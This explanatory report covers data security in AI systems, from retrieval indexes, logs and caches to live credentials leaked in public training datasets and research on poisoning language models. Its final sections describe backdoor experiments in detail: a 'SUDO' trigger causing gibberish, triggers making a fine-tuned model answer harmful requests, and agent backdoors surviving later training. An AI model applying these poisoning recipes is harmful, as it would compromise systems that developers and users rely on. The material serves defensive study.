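# Data security across training, retrieval, embeddings, evaluation and logs in AI systems

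## The data an AI deployment stores and how it moves between stores

Data security means protecting data from unauthorised reading or changes, and from loss. An AI deployment is a model together with the software and data that an organisation puts around it to do a job. The best-known part of its data is the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. An office assistant or a customer chatbot also needs document collections and search indexes, and its developers usually keep test questions and records of what users typed. OWASP (2026), a non-profit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, treats all of this as one data layer, running from the first training sets to users' prompts and the model's outputs.

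A data store is any place where an AI system keeps data, such as a bucket of files in a cloud service, a database, an index, a cache or a log. Much of the data in these stores consists of derived copies, which are made from other data and kept separately from it. Software creates derived copies when it cuts a document into passages, turns those passages into numbers, or logs a user's question. These copies cause much of the difficulty in securing AI systems because access controls on the original data don't protect them.

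### One claim letter at an insurer

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) uses an assistant at an Indian general insurer as its running example. Claims staff ask it about policy wordings and individual files. In a single query, one officer asks whether the Gruha Suraksha policy covers water damage from a burst geyser (in India, a water heater) and what the status of claim 4471 is.

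Suppose the file for claim 4471 contains a three-page letter in which the policyholder describes the flooded kitchen and gives a home address, a phone number and a bank account for the payment. The letter is invented, but the steps it goes through are ordinary.

The three-page letter starts as a source file, probably a PDF, that a clerk or an upload form places in the insurer's document storage. Indexing software then extracts the text and cuts it into chunks, short passages that the system stores and searches as units. In OpenAI's *Retrieval*, a guide to the company's search service for developers, the default chunk is 800 tokens long and shares 400 of them with the next chunk. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 800 tokens fill about a page by the estimate in OpenAI's *Vector embeddings*. The overlap keeps a sentence from losing its context at a cut. With these settings, the letter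 becomes five chunks, and everything except the first and last half-page is in two of them. If the bank account number is on page two, the insurer holds it three times, once in the file and twice in the index.

Next, an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that similar texts get similar lists. The system saves the chunks and embeddings together in a vector database, which can find the stored embeddings closest to a given one. This searchable collection is called the retrieval index.

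### Embeddings and cosine similarity

"Closest" has an exact sense here. One can draw a list of numbers as an arrow, with the numbers as its coordinates, and the usual measure of likeness between two arrows is the cosine of the angle between them. For two lists a and b, multiply the matching numbers, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both arrows:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₖbₖ) / (|a| × |b|)

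For the arrows (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching coordinates add up to 12 + 12 = 24. Each arrow has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 25, so the cosine is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. The arrows point in nearly the same direction, and a search system would treat the two texts as close in meaning. For (3, 4) and (4, −3), the products are 12 and −12, so the cosine is 0. These arrows are at right angles, and the system would treat the texts as unrelated.

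Real embeddings work the same way with many more coordinates. OpenAI's smaller embedding model returns 1,536 numbers by default, and its larger one returns 3,072. OpenAI scales every vector to length 1, so there is no need to divide by the lengths. In the example, (3, 4) becomes (0.6, 0.8) and (4, 3) becomes (0.8, 0.6), and multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the results gives 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

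Embeddings make it possible to search by meaning. OpenAI compares three sentences with the question "When did we go to the moon?" A sentence dating the first lunar landing to July 1969 shares no words with the question and scores 0.65. A sentence about Neil Armstrong scores 0.43. A sentence about eating a moon cake has the most words in common with the question but scores lowest, at 0.28.

Researchers have reconstructed much of a text from its embedding alone, even though an embedding looks to a person like 1,536 meaningless decimals. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy risks in retrieval systems, names leakage from stored embeddings as a main risk, despite the belief that embeddings hide the text. Encryption gives limited protection because ordinary similarity search needs unencrypted vectors. Darapaneni and colleagues conclude that anyone who can read the vector database can read the documents,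 and that the database should have the same protection as the documents.

### How the assistant produces an answer

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) answers a question by fetching relevant chunks and giving them to the model along with the question. This lets an insurer base answers on its own documents, including a letter that arrived this morning, without retraining the model. *Signed but Steerable* (2026), a paper on RAG in devices that work offline, describes the usual sequence, which runs as follows for the officer's question.

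1. The same embedding model that converted the chunks converts the question into an embedding.
2. The vector database compares this embedding with the stored ones and returns the closest chunks. OpenAI's service returns at most ten unless the developer asks for more.
3. In some systems a second model, a reranker, scores each of these chunks against the question and reorders them.
4. The assistant's software assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the conversation so far, the chosen chunks and the question.
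5. The model receives the prompt and generates an answer.

Steps 2 and 3 determine which facts the model has to work with, but the vector comparison in step 2 does not depend on who wrote a chunk, whether it is true, or who is asking. The officer is allowed to see claim 4471, which is in her queue, but is not allowed to see claim 4472. If both contain letters about burst water heaters, the letters will have similar embeddings and the search can return both. The insurer has to add the restriction itself. It can label each chunk with access rights and filter on the labels during the search, keep restricted documents in a separate collection, or discard forbidden chunks after the search. Darapaneni and colleagues rate the last method as insufficient alone for regulated data, because the database has already returned the forbidden chunk and only a single filter keeps it from reaching the model.

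In step 4, the model receives the developer's instructions and the policyholder's letter as one continuous sequence of tokens. Both are the same kind of input, so a sentence in a document can act as an instruction.

### Where the exchange leaves further copies

Unless the insurer runs the model on its own machines, step 5 sends pieces of the letter in a prompt to an inference provider, a company that runs models for others. By default, OpenAI keeps logs for detecting abuse, which may contain prompts and responses, for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it. OpenAI can approve customers for zero data retention (ZDR), a promise not to keep prompts and responses after answering a request. ZDR does not cover OpenAI's hosted vector stores, uploaded files, fine-tuning jobs or evaluations, so a ZDR customer who also keeps the retrieval index with OpenAI leaves the letter's chunks there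 until somebody deletes them.

On the insurer's side, the assistant's software writes a trace log that records each request's prompt, the retrieved text, any use of outside tools, the response and metadata such as the time. This log may hold another copy of the policyholder's bank details, and *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Palanisamy and Chalapathi, 2026) lists such query logs among the places where a RAG system can expose sensitive information. The logs are still worth keeping because they help explain wrong answers. If the assistant wrongly tells the officer that the policy covers the damage, either the clause excluding it never reached the model, or it did and the model contradicted it. Different people fix these two faults, and only a record of what the search returned can show which one occurred. Darapaneni and colleagues tested a simple rule for distinguishing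 them on 600 simulated wrong answers and identified the planted cause in 91% of them.

Data from the logs then moves into other stores. An evaluation set holds the questions, tasks and answers developers use to measure a model, and real questions from officers make good test material. A fine-tuning set holds examples for training an existing model further. Once a developer trains on the letter, traces of it may persist in the model's weights, and nobody can simply delete them like a row in a database. For that reason, Darapaneni and colleagues by default forbid fine-tuning on personal data.

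Data tends to be kept longer as it moves along this path. In LangSmith, LangChain's logging tool, a new trace normally expires after 14 days. The help page *Why are my traces being automatically upgraded to extended retention?* lists what extends this to 400 days: someone adds feedback, an automation rule matches the trace, or the trace joins a queue for human review. If a developer copies the trace into a dataset, LangChain keeps that copy indefinitely. Langfuse's *Data Retention* describes the same arrangement in another tool, where the saved item stays usable after the original trace has expired. According to an older edition of Langfuse's documentation, the traces themselves are also kept indefinitely unless the customer sets a limit. As a result, the exchanges that people find interesting are kept longest, and an exchange about a disputed claim is more likely to be among them than a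 question about office hours.

Caches keep data for a shorter time. A semantic cache saves money by storing a question with its answer and serving that answer to the next person who asks nearly the same question. An answer written for the officer handling claim 4471 can therefore reach an officer who has no right to see it. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend keeping personal data out of the cache and clearing an entry whenever a document it cites changes. They also recommend that the provider's prompt cache, which holds intermediate calculations from recent prompts, expire within minutes. OpenAI lets its prompt cache last up to 24 hours.

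By this point the letter, whole or in pieces, can sit in eight stores.

| Store | Who writes to it | Who reads it | How long the data usually stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document storage (the source file) | Claims staff, upload forms | Claims staff, indexing software | As long as the insurer's schedule for documents requires |
| Retrieval index (chunks and embeddings) | Indexing software | The assistant, on behalf of its users; database administrators | Until someone deletes it, in OpenAI's hosted version |
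| Provider's log (prompts and responses) | The inference provider | The provider's abuse-monitoring systems and reviewers | Up to 30 days at OpenAI by default |
| Trace log | The assistant's software, at each request | Engineers, auditors | 14 or 400 days at LangChain |
| Evaluation set | Developers, often from traces | Developers, testing software, the model under test | No time limit at LangChain |
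| Fine-tuning set | Developers, from documents and traces | Training software | Until someone deletes it, at OpenAI |
| Answer cache | The assistant's software | Anyone whose question is similar enough | Seven days in the policy that Darapaneni and colleagues propose |
| Backup | Scheduled backup software | Administrators, during a recovery | The insurer's own backup schedule decides |

These retention periods come from vendors' published terms and one set of proposed rules. None of these works measures how long companies keep such data in practice. Backups are the least settled case. Darapaneni and colleagues give a retention rule for each of eight kinds of stored state but do not list backups separately.

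### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers describe what can go wrong with a store in terms of three properties. The first, confidentiality, means that only authorised people can read the data. In April 2023, Samsung engineers responsible for proprietary semiconductor code disclosed it to another company by pasting it into a public chatbot to have it checked. As Darapaneni and colleagues point out, this happened without anyone breaking in or stealing a credential (a password, key or token that grants access).

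Integrity means that the data is correct and that nobody has altered it without authority. Someone who can add a note to the claims file might falsely write that the policy covers burst water heaters. The search may then return the note alongside the genuine policy wording, and the officer gets a wrong answer that cites a source.

Availability means that authorised people can get the data when they need it. An ordinary database returns an error when it goes offline, but a RAG system may keep answering without its index. The officer then receives a fluent answer from a model that never had the policy wording in its prompt. The outage looks to her like a normal reply and later, perhaps, like a mistake by the model. Darapaneni and colleagues want such a system to fail visibly instead.

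### How one weak store affects the others

Two rules describe how damage spreads among stores that share data. The first is that a secret copied into several stores is only as safe as its least protected copy. The insurer may guard its document storage with passwords, hardware keys and an alarm on every unusual download, but if an engineer has exported the evaluation set to an open folder, anyone with access to that folder can read the policyholder's bank account number. More security for the document storage will not fix this, so the insurer has to find and secure the weak copy or, better, make fewer copies.

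The other rule is that tampering with a record also affects whatever people or software build from it. Suppose someone changes the sum in the claim letter before indexing. The wrong sum goes into the chunks, their embeddings, the assistant's answer and the trace log. If a developer then turns that trace into a test question, the insurer will grade its next model against the wrong sum. Correcting the PDF doesn't fix any of these, so the insurer must rebuild each one. To do that, it needs provenance, a record of where data came from and what anyone did to it. Deliberately placing or altering data so that the system built on it misbehaves is called poisoning.

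*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) applies the tampering rule to the whole life of a model, as government agencies also do in their own lifecycle models. It divides a system into data, model, distribution and application layers and argues that a compromise anywhere in the data layer spreads to every later layer. It also links the application layer back to the data layer, because developers collect users' feedback from the running application and train on it. False corrections that a user submits to the insurer's assistant could therefore reach the training data of its successor. The paper synthesizes earlier literature and does not measure how often any of this happens.

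The damage from a compromised store depends on what it contains and on what other stores are built from it. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a compromise in any single link can bring down the security of the entire system, but some compromises do less damage. A thief who copies the answer cache learns what it holds but changes nothing elsewhere. Someone who alters an embedding in the index leaves the source file intact, so the insurer can index the file again.

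A little arithmetic shows what the number of stores does to the risk. Let each of n stores have the same probability p of a breach within a year, and suppose for the moment that the breaches are independent. The probability that all n stores get through the year is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the probability of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each store has a 3% chance of leaking in a year, an invented but moderate figure, the chance that at least one leaks is about 11% for four stores and 1 − 0.97⁸, or about 22%, for eight. A policyholder's bank account number held in all eight therefore has about a 22% chance of leaking within the year, although each store looks fairly safe on its own.

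Breaches of different stores tend to occur together because the stores share causes of failure. *Privacy in the Age of AI* (Billiris, Gill and Bandara, 2025) classifies the privacy risks described in 45 earlier studies. Insecure default settings, overly broad access rights and keeping data longer than necessary are among those risks, and none of the three is specific to one store. An administrator who makes one of these mistakes in one store has probably made it in the others. Batzolis and colleagues describe an attacker who takes over the automation that builds and deploys a model. The attacker can then insert a poisoned model, falsify the records so that the model appears to pass its tests, switch off its output filters and silence the alerts.

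Suppose that each of the eight stores still has a 3% chance of a breach, but that 2 percentage points of that risk come from one administrator password that opens all of them. The chance of at least one breach falls from 22% to just under 10%, but the chance of losing all eight in the same year rises from less than one in a trillion to 2%. The average number of breached stores stays at 0.24 a year. Shared causes therefore make years with breaches rarer but much worse, and the simple formula does not show the increase in severity.

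Assuming that layers of defence fail independently can overstate the protection they give. In an illustration with made-up rates, Darapaneni and colleagues assume that a model refuses 60% of malicious prompts, an input filter catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%. If the three fail independently, 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, of attacks get through. But filters from the same model family tend to miss the same attacks, and filters that cannot parse Telugu in Latin letters all miss attacks written that way. If the misses overlap as much as possible, 30% of attacks get through, the same share as with the input filter alone.

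## Working passwords and keys in public training datasets

The company Hugging Face hosts models and datasets for others to reuse, including much of the open data for training models. In mid-2026 the security firm Truffle Security searched Hugging Face's public datasets for passwords and keys. Ayrey reports in *Scanning 7.6 Petabytes of Hugging Face Training Data for Secrets* that the search found 221,303 different credentials that still worked, in 6,003 datasets.

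The search covered 187 million files and 7.6 petabytes. The same firm, Truffle Security, had earlier scanned 400 terabytes of archived web pages, about a nineteenth as much, for *Research finds 12,000 live API keys and passwords in DeepSeek's training data*. The new scan finished without errors on about 670,000 of some 815,000 datasets, so it may have missed keys in the others. Less than 1% of the datasets had working keys, but they include some of the best-known collections of code and web text.

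Truffle Security sells secret scanning, so it benefits from alarming numbers. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) warns that a similar count by another vendor, GitGuardian, is not a census because it depends on which formats the detectors recognise, what the vendor defines as a secret and how it treats duplicates. Truffle Security's count has the same limits, but it is stricter in one respect because it includes only keys that worked when the firm tried them.

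### How a scanner finds a key and tests it

An API key is a string that a program sends with each request to an online service, so that the service knows whose account to use and bill. Many services give their keys a fixed opening and length, which a scanner can search for in any text. Google's API keys, for instance, begin with "AIzaSy". Passwords have no fixed form, so scanners also look for telltale words nearby, such as "SECRET", and measure how random a string looks. The usual measure is Shannon entropy. If p(c) is the share of the string's characters that are c, the entropy in bits is

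H = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c)

with the sum running over the different characters. The string "aaaaaaaa" scores 0, and eight different characters score 3, the highest possible for that length. The word "password" scores 2.75 because only the s repeats, so entropy is a poor guide for short strings. It works better on long ones, since English keeps reusing the same few letters and a random key does not.

These methods raise many false alarms. *WildCode Revisited* (Khanmohammadi, Roy and colleagues, 2025) searched 82,843 ChatGPT conversations containing code and flagged 1,380. Many of the flagged strings were placeholders that ChatGPT had written for the user to fill in. The researchers trained a classifier to remove these, and it classified 99.7% of artificial test strings correctly. It did much worse on the real conversations. It kept 209, but when the researchers read them, only 111 contained real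 secrets.

TruffleHog, Truffle Security's open-source scanner, tests each suspected password or key by trying it at the service that would have issued it. Leon explains in *How TruffleHog Verifies Secrets* that the request must not change any data or cost the owner money. For keys to Amazon's cloud service, AWS, Truffle Security's *Introducing TruffleHog v3* names a request that returns only the identity of the key's holder. According to AWS's *GetCallerIdentity*, this request needs no permissions and works even if an administrator has explicitly forbidden it. A successful reply therefore proves that AWS accepts the key, but not that the key gives access to anything. For a database, the scanner assembles a login from the address, username and password and checks whether the server responds.

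A scanner can misread a service's reply when it tests a key. Some services return an error for a valid key if its owner has used up a quota. Others return a success code for almost every request and state in the text of the reply whether the key is valid. If the network fails, the test doesn't show whether the key works.

After logging in with some of the keys, the firm also checked how much data they gave access to. It collected database sizes, memory counters and the sizes of storage buckets. Ayrey states that nobody read database rows, listed or downloaded files, or changed anything.

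### What the keys opened

The table gives Ayrey's counts for eight groups of credentials. "Token" here means an access credential, not a piece of a word that a model processes.

| Credentials | Number that worked | What they gave access to |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub tokens | 349 | Source code; 223 had full write access to repositories and 110 could publish software packages |
| Docker Hub tokens | 318 | Uploading packaged software that others run |
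| Google service-account keys | 8,557 | 3,811 cloud projects; 1,926 keys could administer apps' databases |
| AWS keys | 3,343 | Cloud accounts; 907 keys could list storage buckets |
| Database logins | 8,594 | Databases holding 3.5 TB in total |
| Keys to AI providers | 11,496 | Use of paid models at the owner's expense |
| Slack tokens and Mailgun keys | 5,885 | Company chat workspaces and email sending |
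| Hugging Face tokens | 787 | Models and datasets; 237 tokens could change them |

Together these groups account for about 39,300 credentials, or 18% of the total. Truffle Security's later post, *768 Leaked Corporate AWS Keys Held Full Admin Rights* (August 2026), reports many more live AWS keys in Hugging Face datasets, 8,482, and does not explain the difference.

The GitHub tokens are few but could do the most damage per key. An attacker with write access to a popular program can add malicious code that reaches everyone who installs the next version. One token belonged to the founder of a widely used registry for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools. The Hugging Face tokens carry a similar risk for AI systems, because someone who can write to a dataset can poison it. Ayrey says stolen keys played a part in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

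Most of the databases look unimportant. Many have names such as "test" or "myfirstdatabase", or belong to to-do apps like those people build in programming tutorials. The median cluster running MongoDB, a common database program, held 2.8 megabytes, which is smaller than many phone photos. Of the 6,121 clusters that accepted a connection, 89 (about 1.5%) exceeded a gigabyte. The largest held 617.7 gigabytes, more than a sixth of the total for all databases. The logins also included one for a server that Ayrey links to a US defence contractor, and a set linked to a Brazilian federal agency.

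The AWS keys gave access to at least 185 terabytes of stored files, but some of these may not be confidential, because companies also use such storage for public images and old logs. The firm therefore checked the settings of the largest accounts and found 51.7 terabytes in buckets that block public access. Some bucket names contained words like "invoice", "customer" and "backup". These settings and names suggest confidential material, but nobody looked inside the buckets to confirm it.

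Two other figures in the post are harder to assess. One credential led to 393 gigabytes of personal data, which the firm estimates covers about 3.7% of the world's population, or some 300 million people. Ayrey is withholding the details until the affected parties have secured the data. The post also gives a "floor" of $920,000 a year for stolen AI use, calculated by multiplying 768 OpenAI and Anthropic keys by a default spending limit of $100 a month. This assumes thieves would use up every account's limit every month without being stopped, so the figure is an illustration rather than a minimum.

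### How a key in a chat became training data

One of the AWS keys belonged to a Brazilian fintech lender. Someone had pasted code containing the key into a chatbot. The code used boto3, Amazon's Python library for controlling AWS, and a developer seeking help with such a script can easily copy the key along with the rest.

The conversation ended up in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of one million chats. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (*LMSYS-Chat-1M*, 2023) collected the chats between April and August 2023 through a free website where anyone could talk to 25 different models without registering. Users had to accept terms that allowed the researchers to release their conversations. The person who pasted the key could consent to the release of their own words, but the lender whose account the key opened may never have heard of the site.

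Before releasing the dataset, the researchers tried to remove conversations with personally identifiable information. They otherwise left the text raw and did not filter for quality, because they wanted the data to reflect real use. A filter for personal data can easily miss an access key, which is a string of random characters and does not look like a name or a phone number. Coding and software were the most common topics, so many users were doing the kind of work that involves keys.

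Zheng and colleagues then fine-tuned models on selections from the log, one of which had 45,000 conversations, and turned 200 of the hardest prompts into a test for other models. It is unclear whether the conversation containing the key was among those selected. Other people republished the dataset, and Ayrey counted about 18 mirrors containing the key. The key still worked when Truffle Security tested it in 2026, roughly three years after the chat.

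Keys leaked the same way, on a larger scale, through a second chat dataset, WildChat. Ai2, a research institute, collected its conversations through free chatbots that required no account. One user pasted a key for Infura, a service that connects software to blockchains, and Truffle Security found that key in 1,131 public datasets. In an independent academic study, Khanmohammadi and colleagues searched WildChat conversations and found 34 different keys that users had pasted, some still in use.

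Most of the keys in the scan came instead from public code and web pages. A developer puts a key in a public GitHub repository, and someone later collects that repository into a large dataset such as The Stack. Other people then filter and repackage the dataset, copying the key each time. As a result, 44% of the working credentials were in more than one dataset, and 19,380 were in ten or more.

### Deleting copies and revoking keys

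Removing the lender's key from LMSYS-Chat-1M would not remove it from the mirrors. If each of the 18 people who published a mirror had a 90% chance of deleting it on request, independently of the others, the chance that all 18 copies would disappear would be 0.9¹⁸, or about 15%. For the 1,131 datasets with the Infura key, even a 99% chance for each would leave only about a 1 in 86,000 chance that all of them would disappear. These rates are invented, and the calculation ignores copies that people downloaded and kept on private machines.

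A trained model can also hold a copy of a password or key from its training data. In *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs*, Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) got deployed models to output keys that match ones in public GitHub code, but they did not test whether those keys still worked.

Revoking a key removes the need to find its copies. A key works only because the service that issued it accepts it at each request. Once the owner or the issuer cancels it there, every copy stops working at once, including copies nobody knows about. Owners usually rotate a key, which means creating a new one, switching their software to it and then revoking the old one. Ayrey explains that a revoked key is a harmless string. An earlier statement in the same post, that revoking the Infura key does nothing about the other copies, is true only in the sense that the text remains in them.

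Revocation cannot recover data that someone has already taken, and it works only for secrets that an issuer can cancel. Leaked keys are therefore easier to deal with than personal information that nobody can cancel. The policyholder in the insurer's claim letter can close a bank account, with some trouble, but nobody can revoke a home address.

Many owners leave leaked keys active. In August 2026 Truffle Security retested 10,616 AWS keys that had leaked in public code, datasets and other places, and 88% still worked. Among working keys with a visible creation date, the median age was five years. AWS had noticed some of the leaks and restricted 929 of the 7,590 user keys that the firm examined more closely. The restriction limits what a key can do, but people can still log in with it.

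Many owners have probably forgotten that the accounts exist. Among the accounts whose spending the firm could read, the median bill for July 2026 was three cents. Others were clearly in use, and 50 had bills of more than $1,000 that month. 768 keys gave full control of a company's AWS account.

Neither Truffle Security nor the publisher of a dataset can cancel someone else's AWS key. The firm contacted the owners of the most dangerous keys, but writing to the owners of all 221,303 was impractical, so it also asked the issuing services to revoke keys in bulk.

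### Filtering before publication

A publisher can scan a dataset for passwords and keys before releasing it, and delete or replace any that turn up. TruffleHog detected the lender's key in 2026, so a similar scan in 2023 would probably have kept it out of LMSYS-Chat-1M and all the mirrors.

False alarms also matter less to a publisher than to a security team that has to investigate each one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues flagged 1,380 conversations, 1.7% of those containing code. Dropping them all would have removed every secret that the patterns caught, with little loss of data. Secrets in other formats would have remained, and the study did not measure how many there were.

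Hugging Face scans its platform with TruffleHog. According to Ayrey, it emails the uploader when a new upload to a public repository contains a working secret. It automatically revokes its own tokens when paying enterprise customers expose them publicly. For other keys, the email helps only if the recipient acts on it, and many keys in the 2026 scan still worked because the recipients had not acted.

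GitHub tries to stop leaks before they reach any dataset. Since February 2024, it has by default blocked developers from uploading secrets it recognises to public repositories, though they can override the block. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) examined how well this works, using a snapshot of 224 million repositories assembled for training models. The block roughly halved the rate at which recognised types of credentials reached public code. But 51.8% of the working credentials were types it does not stop by default, such as database logins.

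Some of these gaps are hard to close. A Google key for showing maps is meant to be visible in a web page, while a key for Google's Gemini models lets anyone who finds it run up a bill. Both begin with the same characters, so GitHub blocks neither. Some of the 543,699 "exposed" credentials may therefore be map keys that their owners published on purpose. GitHub forwards many leaked keys to the services that issued them but does not require those services to revoke them.

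### A breach at a supplier of private training data

AI companies also buy training data that they never publish. Mercor, a start-up whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce this data. In April 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach (Nolan, 2026, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*). Attackers had planted credential-stealing code in LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library that connects applications to AI services. Mercor said it was one of thousands of companies affected.

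The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of data from Mercor, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. In April, reports that the group had also taken customers' datasets were still unconfirmed. Nolan could not establish how the group got the data, but stolen credentials are a plausible explanation, given what the planted code did. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

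The Mercor case differs from the Hugging Face scan because the attackers' code collected credentials from running software, and nobody has reported finding working keys inside Mercor's datasets. But a supplier like Mercor holds data for several competing laboratories. If the reports about customers' datasets are correct, a single breach exposed material from more than one laboratory, and the laboratories' own access controls could not have prevented it.

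## Poisoned training documents and how few are needed

A leaked Hugging Face token is one way to poison a training dataset. An attacker without one can publish the poisoned text on the open web and wait for a developer's crawler, the program that collects web pages, to pick it up. (Planted text can also reach a finished model through its retrieval index, without any training.)

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise every model they trained. The team came from Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Researchers used to express the amount of poison an attacker needs as a percentage of the training data. The danger therefore seemed to shrink as models grew, because even 0.1% of a large model's training data is a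 huge amount of text.

### The 250-document experiment

The researchers planted a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular trigger. Their trigger was the word "SUDO" in angle brackets, and the behaviour was writing gibberish. Each poisoned document opened with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and a long run of random tokens.

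They mixed these documents into the data for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power best. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They used 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents with each combination of model size and amount of data, which gave 24 set-ups, and ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in all.

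To measure gibberish, they used perplexity. If a model gives the tokens of a text the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the perplexity is

exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every token a probability of 1/50 has a perplexity of 50, as if it were choosing among 50 equally likely tokens each time. The team had each model continue 300 ordinary excerpts with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. A rise of 50 indicates visibly broken text. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while the attack failed at every size with 100. Without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote normally.

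Poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The table shows their share of each model's training data, and how many documents an attacker would have needed if the attack required the same share as in the smallest model.

| Weights | Training tokens | Share taken up by 250 documents | Documents needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
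| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Because the attack depends on the number of poisoned documents rather than their percentage of the training data, a developer can't dilute the poison by collecting more clean text, and a bigger crawl gives the attacker more places to plant the 250 documents. The number is only roughly constant. In charts published by Anthropic, the two largest models began to produce gibberish after training on 100 to 125 poisoned documents and the smallest after 150 to 250, so the larger models seem to have learned the behavior slightly faster.

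The result is narrow. Gibberish does little harm, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. A model with 13 billion weights is also small by current standards. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out that the experiment does not prove that 250 documents could teach a leading model something complex, such as leaking data.

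### When the number matters and when the percentage does

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern with a second behaviour, switching from English to German after a trigger. They resumed training a half-finished public model with 6.9 billion weights and poisoned between 0.1% and 5% of the data. The attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

It also held in fine-tuning. There the team taught Llama 3.1, a model with 8 billion weights, to answer harmful requests whenever a trigger followed them. They fitted a formula to the results, with n for the total number of examples and β for the number of poisoned ones:

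success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

For a 50% success rate, the formula gives about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000, so an attacker needs about three more when the dataset is a hundred times larger. The researchers warn that other formulas would fit the same results, so the exact figures are not very reliable outside the range they tested.

*Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, February 2026) is a partial rebuttal. The researchers fine-tuned models to admire a country, a religion or a politician in general, with no trigger. A mixture of 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples worked as well as one of 4,000 and 6,000, and they conclude that success depends on the percentage of poisoned examples rather than the number. This comparison alone can't rule out that both mixtures had reached the method's maximum effect.

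A reader's comment under their post offers a good explanation for the difference. Ordinary text is full of opinions, so clean examples counteract a planted opinion. But ordinary text almost never contains "SUDO" in angle brackets, so it teaches the model nothing about what should follow that trigger.

Work on general damage to a model fits this explanation. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) measured how much worse models predict clean text when a share ε of their training tokens is corrupt. The relative rise in perplexity was close to C × εᵃ, where C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. They prove that if the training objective changed smoothly with ε, a would normally equal 2, and halving the share would cut the damage to a quarter. But their own models gave fractional values of a. In both cases the damage shrinks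 with the share, so diluting the poison helps against this kind of attack.

More complicated backdoors need more poisoned examples. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026), the trigger was up to ten strings that all had to appear together. With ten strings, most runs failed even after 10,000 examples. *Kerkoporta* (2026) tried to plant a harmful action in coding agents, which are models that write and run programs. Poisoning up to 10% of the fine-tuning data had no effect on tasks that didn't resemble the training examples.

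Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) report the most worrying extension in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which 0.1% was poison, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. With the more effective of two kinds of trigger, the largest agent issued an attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 93% of test prompts, and the smallest did so on 13%. This measure makes the attack look more reliable than it is, since a prompt that works on only 8% of attempts has a 93% chance of working at least once in 32. But an agent in daily use may encounter a trigger many times, and the attacker may need only one success.

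That attack used about 500,000 documents. In a single training run with the weaker kind of trigger and 2,500 documents, ten times as many as reliably produced gibberish, the command appeared on only 1.4% of prompts. Hu and colleagues trained all three model sizes on the same amount of data, so their experiment doesn't show whether the number of documents needed to produce a harmful action stays constant as training sets grow.

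### Whether later training removes the backdoor

After pretraining, developers train a model further to make it follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the gibberish backdoor survives this training, but they did test the German one. Further pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. Brief training on examples in which the model answers German questions in English worked much better, and brought the backdoor's success rate in the 6.9-billion-weight model almost to zero.

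This probably overstates the protection, because those examples trained the model directly against the planted behaviour, and a developer who doesn't know about a backdoor can't choose examples that target it. In the experiment by Hu and colleagues, the clean training did not target the planted command, and the backdoor survived training on instruction examples, training on human preferences and reinforcement learning. Tests of ordinary ability did not reveal the backdoor.

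Broad opinions seem to fade more easily. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) trained models on planted text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. With 0.1% of the tokens poisoned, their largest model, of 1.3 billion weights, leaned towards the favoured company 19 percentage points more often than a clean model did. After clean instruction training, the gap was 2.6 points. Larger models kept less of the bias, whereas in the work by Hu and colleagues they kept more of the backdoor. The trigger may explain this difference too, because instruction training includes ordinary comparisons but rarely includes a planted trigger.

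### How poisoned documents get into a training set

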